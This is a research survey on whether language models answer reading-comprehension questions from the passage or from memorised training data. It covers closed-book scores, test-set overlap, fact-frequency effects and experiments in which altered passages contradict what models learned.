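Misleading words had little effect on BERT's answers about capitals, which adds to the evidence that it had stored facts about them. Guessing probably accounts for much more of its score on people's languages, nationalities and birthplaces. The large effect of reasoning on newer models' recall of stored facts is hard to explain by guessing alone.

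Correct guesses are as much of a problem for a reading comprehension test as recalled facts. Cao and colleagues gave BERT-large a Wikipedia paragraph before each of LAMA's statements. When the paragraph contained the answer, the model's score rose from 34.8% to 64.1%, so it clearly used the text. But the score it got without the paragraph, whether by recall or by guessing, was already more than half the score it got with it.

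Current models can often answer questions about famous people without guessing. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) studied models that label texts about public figures, and found that three models recalled the figures' gender correctly more than 99.9% of the time and whether they were still alive 95–97% of the time. Such a model could answer a question about one of these people even if the passage didn't contain the answer.

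Removing every question that a model can answer closed-book would probably not solve the problem, because the passage in a reading comprehension test may prompt the model to recall other facts it has memorised. In the storage test in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, models supplied many facts after reading the part of the article that comes before the answer, even though they failed to answer plain questions about the same facts.

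## How many test questions can a model answer without the passage?

The simplest way to find out is to remove the passage and count the correct answers. Kaushik and Lipton did this for five tests in 2018, shortly before BERT came out. For each test, they trained one model on the normal data, one on questions with scrambled passages, and one on passages with random questions.

Of the five tests, only SQuAD uses Wikipedia. CNN and Who-did-What both use news stories, but CNN replaces the names with codes. In the Children's Book Test, a model gets 20 sentences from a story and chooses the missing word in the next sentence from ten options. bAbI consists of simple stories that a program generated from a vocabulary of 150 words.

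| Score, % | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |

In some parts of these tests, models scored about the same with or without the passage. When the missing word in the Children's Book Test was a preposition, a simpler model got 56.9% right without the story and 55.2% with it. On one of bAbI's 20 tasks, a model scored 91% from the question alone and 93% with the story added.

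A model can get these results without any knowledge of the world. It can often guess a missing preposition from the words around it, and it can do well on artificial questions by learning which answers come up most often. Who-did-What may be an exception. Kaushik and Lipton suspected that models tested on it had memorised facts about particular people from the training stories, which the codes that replace names in CNN prevent. The question-only score was much lower on CNN, as they would expect, but CNN is also harder to guess because its passages contain 26 names on average, far more than the short lists of choices in Who-did-What.

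SQuAD held up best, and Kaushik and Lipton praised its design, but their question-only test of it was rather artificial. The SQuAD model was an extractive reader, which needs text to select from, so they gave it the answers to the relevant questions in random order, with random words in between. Its score of 4.0% suggests that the wording of a SQuAD question rarely reveals which of several phrases is the answer. The score doesn't show how many answers a pretrained language model could recall from Wikipedia, because the model they tested wasn't one.

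BERT was trained on Wikipedia, and it could often answer when most of the question was missing. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT model on five question-answering datasets. They then gave it the normal test passages, but cut each question down to its first word or removed it.

| BERT-base, F1 | Full question | First word only | No question |
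|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 22.8 | 49.5 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 50.3 | 32.7 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 31.8 | 30.4 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 26.3 | 13.4 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 22.4 | 20.2 |

On SQuAD 2.0, BERT did better with no question than with one word of the question. This is mainly because some of the questions have no answer in the passage, a model gets credit for saying so, and BERT was right about these more often when it saw no question. All five tests included some unanswerable questions, so this may have raised the other scores in the last column too.

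A first word such as "who" or "when" shows what kind of answer a question needs. Sen and Saffari wrote a simple rule that uses only this word. It answers every "who" question with the first person named in the passage, every "when" question with the first date, and so on. On every test except NewsQA, the rule scored more than 40% of what BERT scored with the full question.

### Answering from memory alone

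A generative reader needs no passage, real or scrambled. T5 learned in pretraining to restore missing stretches of text. Given "President Franklin ___ born ___ January 1882", it had to supply "D. Roosevelt was" and "in". Roberts and colleagues then fine-tuned it on questions and answers without passages, teaching it to answer "When was Franklin D. Roosevelt born?" with "1882".

Predicting a missing word like "in" teaches a model more about grammar than about facts. Roberts and colleagues therefore trained some versions of T5 for another 100,000 steps on Wikipedia sentences in which the missing part was always a name or a date, such as "January 1882".

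| Closed-book score, % | Parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 220 million | 25.9 | 29.1 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 28.5 | 35.9 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 30.4 | 43.4 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 32.6 | 50.1 |
| T5-11B, with extra training on names and dates | 11 billion | 34.8 | 60.5 |

Larger models did better on both tests, but size helped much more on TriviaQA. The extra training also helped more there, adding about 10 points compared with 2 on Natural Questions. For comparison, the best system that could search Wikipedia scored 41.5% on Natural Questions at the time.

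More Wikipedia text did not help by itself. Roberts and colleagues trained T5 further on Wikipedia articles with random stretches missing, as in its original pretraining, and its scores barely changed. They suggest that T5 had already seen many of these articles in C4, the web text it was trained on. They also trained a new T5 only on Wikipedia, for up to a trillion tokens, and it did far worse. Wikipedia was probably so small that the model learned its text too closely to apply what it had learned to questions.

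Training on the same Wikipedia sentences, but with random stretches left out instead of names and dates, brought no significant gain either. So T5's improvement came from training it to fill in facts rather than from more Wikipedia text.

Automatic scoring also marks some correct answers wrong. Roberts and colleagues read 150 of T5's answers to Natural Questions that had been marked wrong. Twenty were right but worded differently, such as "Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew" for the actress Kate Mulgrew. Another 20 were correct answers missing from the dataset, and 17 belonged to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the article or date they referred to. Correcting for all this would raise the model's score to an estimated 57.8%. The researchers didn't check for lucky guesses among the answers marked right, and discounting any would lower the score.

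### Test questions that repeat training questions

T5 could also have learned answers during fine-tuning, when it trained on tens of thousands of questions from the same datasets. Lewis and colleagues found that many test questions had near-duplicates in the training set, which made their answers easy to learn. Even when a question was new, its answer often appeared in the training set. The researchers compared answers by computer, and had people compare a sample of 1,000 questions from each test with training questions that had similar answers.

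| Share of the test, % | Question has a near-duplicate in the training set | Answer also in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.5 | 63.6 |
| TriviaQA | 33.6 | 71.7 |
| WebQuestions | 27.5 | 57.9 |

In a sample of 100 duplicates, 81 differed from the training question by only a word or two, so they were easy to spot. A few were much harder to match. One test question was about the North Sea island where St Aidan and St Cuthbert both lived, while the matching training question was about an island that has a monastery and shares its name with a folk-rock band.

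The largest T5 model, with the extra training on names and dates, scored 36.6% on Natural Questions in this study. It got 77.2% of the near-duplicates right, 22.2% of the new questions whose answers were in the training set, and 9.4% of the questions whose answers were not. Near-duplicates made up about 32.5% of the test, so they contributed roughly

0.325 × 77.2 ≈ 25

of the 36.6 points. T5 might have known some of these answers from pretraining anyway, but the score can't show how many.

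Lewis and colleagues also tried a program that finds the most similar training question and copies its answer. It scored 26.7% on Natural Questions, slightly more than the 25.9% that Roberts and colleagues report for T5-Base. A closed-book score at this level is therefore weak evidence that a fine-tuned model has recalled anything from pretraining.

On average, the systems in the study scored 63 percentage points higher on repeated questions than on new ones. Repetition doesn't explain all of this gap. Common answers, such as countries and famous people, are likely to be in the training set, so questions with new answers tend to be about rarer things. Systems that could search Wikipedia also did worse on questions with new answers. The best of them scored 71.3% on the near-duplicates in Natural Questions and 34.5% on the questions with new answers.

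The share of these questions that T5 could answer from pretraining alone is probably between 9.4% and its overall score of 36.6%. Later researchers have mostly avoided this problem by putting a few example questions in the model's input instead of fine-tuning it, but the pretraining data may still include test questions from the web.

### Which facts a model recalls

A model is more likely to recall a fact that appeared often in its training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured this for questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For example, for the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", whose answer is "Florence", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They used a program to identify the people, places and other things named in each document.

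They applied this method to BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, its accuracy rose from 25% for questions with about 10 such documents to more than 55% for questions with about 10,000. That is an average gain of about 10 points for each tenfold increase in documents. The first tenfold increase takes 90 more documents, but the last takes 9,000. A few dozen extra web pages could therefore make a real difference to whether a model learns an obscure fact, but hardly any difference for a famous one.

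The counts are approximate, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without stating that he was born there. In a sample of 300 documents that the researchers read, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it. Counting the subject or the answer alone, as Petroni and colleagues had done for the answers in LAMA, worked less well. Among questions whose subject and answer rarely appeared together, neither count predicted accuracy.

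People who could read the relevant Wikipedia page did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the effect of the documents directly. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, then removed the documents relevant to a sample of TriviaQA questions and trained a new model on the rest.

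The new model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that originally had few, because the first model had also done poorly on those. This is good evidence that the documents themselves help a model learn the answers. However, removing them cut C4 by about 30%, so the new model trained on less text and was slightly worse in general, which might account for a small part of the difference.

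Kandpal and colleagues estimated from the trend in BLOOM models of different sizes that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts, more than 5,000 times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. The estimate assumed that developers would make models larger without changing how they learn from the text.

Training data is often secret, so researchers have used Wikipedia to estimate how well known a fact is. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, about 14,000 questions made from Wikidata, and measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. GPT-3 got 35% of the questions right. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects it got 19%, only slightly more than a model with 6 billion parameters, which got about 15%.

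A subject's popularity can also help reveal guessing, because a model that recalls its answers should do better on well-known subjects. Accuracy rose with popularity for questions about who directed a film. For questions about which country something is in, accuracy was high but not clearly related to popularity, which suggests that models often guessed the country from the name.

But some facts about famous subjects are obscure, so Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, counted how often Wikipedia states a particular kind of fact about a subject, such as where George H. W. Bush was educated. Even a model with 770 million parameters answered up to 80% of questions correctly when the count was above 1,000, though some of these questions, such as which country Chicago is in, are probably easy to guess. Larger models also did well on frequently stated facts about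 little-known subjects.

In one of their examples, a passage made GPT-3.5's answer worse. Without the passage, the model correctly answered that Bush went to Yale. Given a passage about his presidential library, which is on the campus of Texas A&M University, it named that university instead.

SQuAD's articles are about prominent subjects, but a question on one paragraph can be about a detail that few other pages mention. An estimate based only on the articles' popularity would therefore overstate how many answers a model is likely to have memorised.

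### Training a model to remember Wikipedia

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues at Meta (2025) found a much more effective way to teach a model the contents of Wikipedia than repeating the articles. They asked a model to suggest ways of studying an article, such as paraphrasing it, quizzing itself or putting the events on a timeline. The model then used each method to write new text about the article, and they trained it on this text.

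They first tried this on 3,449 SimpleQA questions that have a Wikipedia article as a source. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on these articles and compared several ways of turning them into training text.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct, % |
|---|---|
| Closed-book, no extra training | 7.4 |
| Closed-book, after repeating the articles | 15.9 |
| Closed-book, after training on paraphrases | 25.7 |
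| Closed-book, after training on generated questions and answers | 47.9 |
| Closed-book, after Active Reading | 66.3 |
| With the articles to read, no extra training | 65.9 |

After this training, the model answered as many questions from memory as the original model did with the articles, so you couldn't tell from the two scores alone which model had been given them. Models can score higher with the articles, though, and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama trained to follow instructions got 90.6% right.

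The 66.3% score also reflects favourable conditions. This training covered only about 0.1% of Wikipedia's articles, and the prompt specified the kind of test to prepare for. Without that information, the model scored 63.3%. When the researchers first added more articles, the model recalled much less about the original ones. They fixed this mainly by raising the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, and by mixing in more ordinary web text.

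Lin and colleagues then applied the method to all of Wikipedia. They generated a trillion tokens of text from 6 million articles and trained Llama 3.1 8B on it four times, along with an equal amount of ordinary text. They called the resulting model WikiExpert.

| Closed-book score, % | Parameters | SimpleQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 7.3 | 29.0 | 64.3 |
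| WikiExpert | 8 billion | 23.5 | 31.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 17.1 | 41.5 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 24.9 | 40.0 | 82.9 |

WikiExpert tripled its score on SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, and beat a Llama model 50 times its size. It gained much less on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where the larger models stayed well ahead. One likely reason is that these two tests ask more about well-known facts, which the original model had many chances to learn.

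The results help explain why plain training on Wikipedia did so little for T5. A model seems to need to see a fact in many different forms before it can use that fact to answer questions. Wei and colleagues found the same with paraphrased biographies in *Hubble*. The results also weaken the old forecast of a quadrillion parameters, since developers can improve a model's recall of rare facts by changing either the training text or the model's size.

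### How much the largest models know

Large models can now answer many obscure questions with no passage and no search. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of difficulty. Many ask when an institution was founded, while others ask for a computer scientist's research area and an example of their work. Li assigned most questions to a level by testing six models of increasing strength and finding the weakest that could answer each question.

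Among the proprietary models Li ranked, GPT-5.5 Pro scored highest, at 83.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 82.6% and Claude Fable 5 at 80.5%. Li left out Google's newest models because one of them had helped set the difficulty levels, which inflated their scores. The percentages depend on the mix of easy and hard questions, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that a model knows 80% of all facts or could answer 80% of a reading comprehension test. At the hardest level, the leading models got about 22–28% right, and Li attributes part of that to lucky guesses.

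Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points. Newer models were not clearly better than older ones of the same size. Li argues that developers can make reasoning more efficient, but that a fact such as a founding year takes up a certain amount of space however capable the model is.

Li's result may show only that ordinary training methods haven't become much better at storing facts. WikiExpert recalled far more than another model of exactly the same size, but it had trained on four trillion tokens of text about Wikipedia. Developers don't usually train models this way.

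A closed-book score also depends on how often a model declines to answer. Without a separate reasoning step, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5%, Opus 4.7 scored 67.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%. Li suspects that the later versions scored lower because they answered "I don't know" more often, which earns no points, and not because they had lost any knowledge. A low closed-book score may therefore understate how many memorised facts a model could use when it has a passage.

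### Recent tests without the passage

Some test designers now remove questions that models can answer without the source text. *RECON* (2026), a test of how AI agents combine information from long documents, began with 1,604 questions. Its designers gave them to three models without the documents and removed the 190 (11.8%) that more than one model answered correctly. The models had instructions to answer only if confident, so some questions whose answers a model had partly memorised probably stayed in.

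*MemGym* (2026) tests whether AI agents retain information over long tasks. In an early trial, a model scored 70–85% without access to the information it was supposed to have retained. The designers then replaced the real names and numbers with invented ones and fixed some other problems. After that, the score was 11.3% without the information and 80.8% with it.

In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) also repeated the experiment on SQuAD, using nanochat, a family of small models trained on 97 million public educational web pages. For each question, they searched these pages for the answer's exact words, then had a language model check whether the surrounding text answered the question. They found answers to 70.9% of the 10,570 questions in SQuAD's development set and to 66.2% of those in Natural Questions.

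On the SQuAD questions whose answers appear in the training data, the five models with about 2 billion parameters got 11–17% right without the passage and 67–72% right with the original passage. These figures count a response as correct if it contains a reference answer. When a language model judged the responses, the best results were about 23% without the passage and 78% with it. Smaller nanochat models, with 561 million parameters, got almost none right without the passage and less than 10% right with it.

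The closed-book scores depended strongly on how often the answer appeared in the training data. The larger models were more than twice as accurate when the researchers found the answer in more than 50 training documents as when they found it in 1–5. On SQuAD, repetition made less difference when the models also got a relevant extract from the training data.

For one of the models, Gu and colleagues also report results on the remaining 29.1% of SQuAD questions, whose answers they hadn't found in the training data. It got 1.5% of these right closed-book and 55.4% with the passage, compared with 11.4% and 67.2% on the other questions. This is enough to estimate its scores on the whole development set:

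without the passage: 0.709 × 11.4 + 0.291 × 1.5 ≈ 8.5%

with the passage: 0.709 × 67.2 + 0.291 × 55.4 ≈ 63.8%

So this model could answer about one in twelve SQuAD questions without the passage. This estimate covers the full set, including the many questions that make little sense on their own, while LAMA's result covers 305 selected questions. The 1.5% suggests that a model rarely gets a SQuAD answer right by guessing.

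Other recent experiments have produced both lower and higher figures. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, tested several OLMo models on questions whose Wikipedia passages had since changed. Without the passages, the models answered 2–6% of the SQuAD questions and 3–9% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. They scored 36–61% on BoolQ, but its questions are yes-or-no, so random guessing would get about half of them right.

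Cohen and colleagues report closed-book SQuAD scores of 11–40% for their models trained on ordinary text, and less than 2% for those trained on text with codes in place of names. They had fine-tuned all of these models on SQuAD's training questions and trained some on little besides Wikipedia, both of which could have raised the ordinary models' scores. The very low scores of the other models suggest that most of the ordinary models' correct answers depended on knowing facts about particular names.

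All these models are small by current standards, and a larger one would probably remember more. But its closed-book score on SQuAD would still be limited, because a model cannot identify the university a question refers to if only the passage names it.

Having seen an answer in training may help a model even when it has the passage. Given SQuAD's own passages, the best nanochat model got 72.1% of the questions right if the answer was in its training data and 61.0% if it wasn't. Familiar facts may be easier to find in a passage, but an answer that appears nowhere in 97 million web pages may also be a long or unusual phrase, which is harder to reproduce exactly. When a language model graded the responses and could accept other wordings, the gap shrank from 11 points to about 4.

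## Which does a model follow when the passage contradicts what it learned?

Longpre and colleagues changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the First World War, and the model's answer showed whether it was relying on the passage or on its memory. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict because the passage contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue that only a contradiction can show whether a model is following a passage or just happens to agree with it.

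This kind of test works only if the model has stored a fact and the passage contradicts it. An early experiment with BERT used passages that didn't contradict what the model had stored, but it did show that BERT could use a passage without being trained to do so.

### Helpful and misleading passages

Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, gave BERT-large the LAMA statements again, this time with a passage after each one. The relevant passages were Wikipedia sentences about the subject, which often contained the answer. DrQA retrieved other passages from Wikipedia, and a language model wrote others, each five sentences long, in response to the question. The misleading passages belonged to a different subject with a different answer.

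| BERT-large, P@1, % | No passage | Relevant | Found by search | Written by a model | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 10.5 | 78.0 | 40.8 | 5.3 | 9.5 |
| T-REx | 32.3 | 62.6 | 43.1 | 31.1 | 31.8 |
| SQuAD | 17.4 | 61.7 | 34.3 | 15.8 | 17.4 |

The clearest evidence that BERT reads the passage comes from dates of birth. It got 1.4% of them right without a passage and 98.1% with a relevant one. Since it could recall almost none of the dates, it must have taken nearly all of them from the text.

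The misleading passages did little to lower BERT's scores, but they didn't contradict anything it had learned. When BERT was asked what position the Italian footballer Giacomo Tedesco played, for example, the misleading passage was about the trade of a baseball pitcher. The scores show that BERT could disregard text about someone else, but they don't show whether it would follow the passage or its training if the two conflicted.

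Even this ability depended on the format. In pretraining, BERT had also learned to judge whether one piece of text follows another in the same document. It classified 94% or more of the relevant passages as a continuation of the statement, but only 10–14% of the misleading ones. When Petroni and colleagues removed the marker between the statement and the passage, the misleading passages lowered BERT's average score by 12.4 points instead of 0.5. This may help explain why a single misleading word in front of a statement hurt performance so much in Kassner and Schütze's tests.

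### Replacing the answer throughout a passage

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on Natural Questions, giving it each question with one passage found by a search program. To create contradictions, they then took questions whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number, and replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with a different answer of the same type, chosen at random from the dataset.

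They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unaltered passage. If a model can't find "Germany" in the original text, its failure to find "Taiwan" reveals nothing about memory. They then classified each new answer as original ("Germany"), substitute ("Taiwan") or other. The memorisation ratio compares the first two:

memorisation ratio = original ÷ (original + substitute)

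Suppose a model answers 100 questions about altered passages and gives 20 original answers, 50 substitutes and 30 others. Its memorisation ratio is 20 ÷ (20 + 50) = 29%. The ratio excludes the 30 other answers, so a model with 2 original answers, 5 substitutes and 93 others would also score 29%, even though the altered passages had left it almost unable to answer.

The invented figures are close to real ones. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) cites a result from the earlier study in which 17% of answers were the original and 47% were the substitute. That gives a ratio of 27%, which excludes the other 36% of answers.

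Longpre and colleagues read 40 of these other answers and found that 19 weren't in the passage. For example, when an altered passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" (Spanish for "the crazy chicken") means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". A few answers were wrongly counted as other because exact match is so strict, such as "the astros" when the original answer was "the Houston Astros".

Some of this instability has causes other than contradiction. When the researchers replaced an answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", the model still gave some other answer at least 15% of the time. People also judged fewer of the altered passages fluent (84%, compared with 98% of the originals) and found the expected answer in fewer of them (82%, compared with 91%).

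A low ratio is also ambiguous, because the researchers checked that the model could answer with the original passage but not that it could answer without one. A model that gives the substitute may have followed the passage instead of its memory, or it may not have memorised the fact.

### What makes a model keep the original answer

Longpre and colleagues compared versions of T5 with 60 million to 11 billion parameters and found that larger models kept the original answer more often. On questions whose answers the models had seen in fine-tuning, the memorisation ratio (how often a model gave the original answer rather than the passage's) rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest. A larger model probably stores more answers that can conflict with the passage.

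The ratio was also higher when the fine-tuning passages were worse. If a passage doesn't contain the answer, the model can get the question right only by recalling or guessing it, so training on such passages rewards the model for ignoring the text.

The memorisation ratio was negligible for an extractive reader, which is almost guaranteed because the original answer is no longer in the passage. But the reader still gave an answer other than the substitute at least 15% of the time, and 27% of the time on news articles, which it hadn't trained on. It had answered all of these questions correctly before the change, so a low memorisation ratio doesn't mean that a model reads reliably.

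The researchers then tried to train T5 to stop answering from memory when the passage contradicted it. They made an altered copy of every training passage that contained the answer and added these copies to the training data, enlarging it by about a quarter. The table shows the effect on exact match with unaltered passages and on the memorisation ratio.

| Questions | Ratio before, % | Ratio after, % | Exact match before, % | Exact match after, % |
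|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, training set | 29.5 | 2.6 | 70.9 | 64.9 |
| Natural Questions, development set, answer seen in fine-tuning | 27.1 | 1.9 | 62.7 | 64.2 |
| Natural Questions, development set, answer not seen | 1.5 | 0.0 | 32.9 | 40.0 |
| NewsQA | 9.3 | 0.6 | 21.4 | 25.8 |

The model got worse only on the training questions, where recalling answers had helped it. On ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers, its score rose by 7 points, so relying on memory had apparently been hurting its reading comprehension.

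Ju and colleagues have since built a much larger collection for this kind of training, with 99,094 altered items from SQuAD and TriviaQA. They could alter only 57% of their original items, mostly because their program replaces only names, dates and numbers. It would miss many descriptive phrases and common nouns, so this method can't easily test a question like the one about what makes rain fall.

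### Did the answers come from pretraining or fine-tuning?

The ratio was 27.1% for answers that appeared in the fine-tuning data and 1.5% for answers that didn't, so most of the memorised answers seem to have come from fine-tuning. T5 could also have learned many of the answers from Wikipedia, which was in its pretraining data, but if it had mainly relied on these, the ratio should have been fairly high for both groups.

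Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with a different reader. On Natural Questions, the ratio was 4.1% when the answer was in the fine-tuning data and 0.45% when it wasn't. On TriviaQA, the ratios were 9.4% and 2.8%. They concluded that the effect came almost entirely from fine-tuning.

That may be too strong, because answers that appear in both the training and test questions tend to be common ones, which a model could also have learned well in pretraining. And in the largest versions of T5, the ratio rose even for answers that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

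Still, the 27% mostly reflects answers the model had learned from the dataset's own training questions, so it is a poor estimate of how much training on Wikipedia inflates a reading score. It is also a poor guide to current chat models, which are usually tested without fine-tuning on the dataset's questions.

### Readers with many passages

Chen and colleagues objected that giving a model a single passage is unrealistic, because systems that search Wikipedia usually supply many. They used a model that can combine up to 100 passages, based on the 770-million-parameter T5, and replaced the answer in every passage.

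| Passages in training | Passages in the test | Ratio on Natural Questions, % | Ratio on TriviaQA, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14.1 | 34.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.4 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.6 | 8.5 |

A reader trained with many passages rarely answered from memory, even when it was given only one passage in the test. The more likely reason is that its training passages had usually contained the answer, since the number of altered passages in the test can't fully explain the result. For Natural Questions, the answer appeared in a single retrieved passage 48.5% of the time and in at least one of 100 passages 88.7% of the time.

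This agrees with the earlier finding about poor passages in fine-tuning. It also suggests that models fine-tuned on SQuAD, where the passage always contains the answer, probably relied on stored answers less than the 27% would imply.

Memory mattered more when the passages disagreed with one another. When the researchers altered a random half of the passages containing the answer, the reader gave the original answer to 52% of the questions in Natural Questions and the substitute to 25%. On TriviaQA, it gave the original to 59% and the substitute to 15%. A reader with no preference would have given the two about equally often. Some altered passages were awkward, which may explain part of the difference, but the researchers concluded that the reader was using its memory to break ties.

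They also found that a model can take its answer from a passage without understanding it. The researchers edited sentences so that they no longer supported the original answer. For a question about when the Buffalo Bills last won their division, the passage originally gave 1995, and they changed the sentence to "the 1995 Bills did not win". When given a single edited passage, the model still gave the original answer 75% of the time. It could have produced "1995" from memory or by careless copying, but it seldom relied on memory in the other tests, so copying is the more likely cause.

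### How current models respond

Most current models follow a passage that contradicts what they learned unless the prompt discourages it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions from PopQA, each preceded by a single false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (Gus Trikonis directed the film). In a second version, the model first answered the question without the sentence, then saw the sentence with a note that a new source disagreed. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the text might contain errors.

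| Answers that followed the false sentence, % | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

When the prompt instead told the models to use only the document, all five followed the false sentence almost every time. The instruction made far more difference than anything else in the experiment.

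Without the false sentence, the models could answer only 40–62% of the questions correctly, so many of these cases weren't true conflicts. But missing knowledge doesn't explain the results. In another version, Jeripity Venkata included the models' earlier answers in the same prompt. Even on questions it had answered correctly, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98% of the time and Claude 93%, while Llama did so only 57% of the time. However, the test required very little reading, because each text was a single sentence that repeated most of the question's words.

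The same paper contrasts these results with those of Longpre and colleagues, and reports that models in the Longpre study ignored the passage about 47% of the time. This appears to be a mistake, since 47% is the share of answers that followed the passage. The paper also suggests that models resist substituted passages because those passages are incoherent, but doesn't test this directly.

Fouilhé and colleagues first gave models bare contradictions such as "The capital of Poland is London", then replaced them with coherent passages of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the false claim. All 31 models became more likely to give the false answer, by 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19.

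In their experiments, as with T5, larger models tended to keep the memorised answer more often. Later training lowered reliance on memory by about 13 points on average in Alibaba's Qwen3 models but raised it by 21 points in one version of Mistral's Ministral 3. They also checked what each model could recall without a contradiction. Some of the smaller models couldn't name the author of any book in the test, so when they followed a false statement about an author, they had no memorised answer to override.

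#### Famous facts

Models are often less likely to abandon well-known facts. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, when Claude answered a question before reading a false sentence, it switched to the false answer for 95% of questions about the least-viewed third of Wikipedia subjects and 72% of those about the most-viewed third. For Llama, the figures were 85% and 54%. When the models read the false sentence without answering first, the subject's popularity made almost no difference, except for Llama.

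Fouilhé and colleagues found a clear effect of this kind in 17 of their 31 models, but none in Qwen3-32B, the largest. They suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were least likely to follow a passage that contradicted what they had learned when the fact was one that changes over time or that people dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted the models' behaviour better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when using the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry as the measure, perhaps because most of the questions were about settled matters such as who directed a film.

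#### Plausible and implausible contradictions

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) compares plausible contradictions with absurd ones. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder, a plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity caused them, and an absurd one is that a dance party did.

Even when the prompt told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge, plausible contradictions misled it much more often than implausible ones. It got 89.2% right when the passage agreed with what it had learned, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible.

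When the prompt told the model to use only the passage, its score was about 31 points lower on passages that implausibly contradicted what it had learned than on passages that agreed with it. Compliance was nearly perfect in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, but the task here was harder because the model had to draw its answer from a longer passage and then choose among four options. When models only had to copy out the relevant sentence, contradictions made little difference. A model may be able to find a claim that contradicts what it learned but have difficulty answering further questions as if the claim were true.

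*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) also reports mixed results. Models usually adopted the text's answer in all but one of its datasets, and GPT and Claude kept their own answers most often. Models most often followed the text without mentioning any conflict. They were least likely to mention a conflict in the psychology dataset, which misled them most.

In on-policy distillation, a smaller model generates text and learns from a stronger model's feedback on it. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) reports that this training can raise the smaller model's accuracy while making its answers depend less on the evidence in the document. An ordinary reading score would show only the gain in accuracy.

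### What if the passage is hard to believe?

One altered passage in Ju and colleagues' collection gives the actor David Soul's birthplace as "Amritsar, Illinois" and later mentions the "Amritsar White Sox". A reader who answered "Chicago" might have read the passage closely and concluded that it contained an error.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that there may be good reason to doubt such a text. They also replaced answers with ones of the wrong type, so that the United Nations guarded the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter. When they replaced a date or number with a name, T5 still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. This could be a sensible response to a nonsensical passage, but T5 might also have defaulted to an answer it had learned in fine-tuning.

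An original answer therefore shows that the model used its memory, but not that it failed to read the passage. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* provides some support for this distinction. Every model tested was more likely to keep its own answer when it pointed out the conflict, which it could do only if it had taken in the passage.

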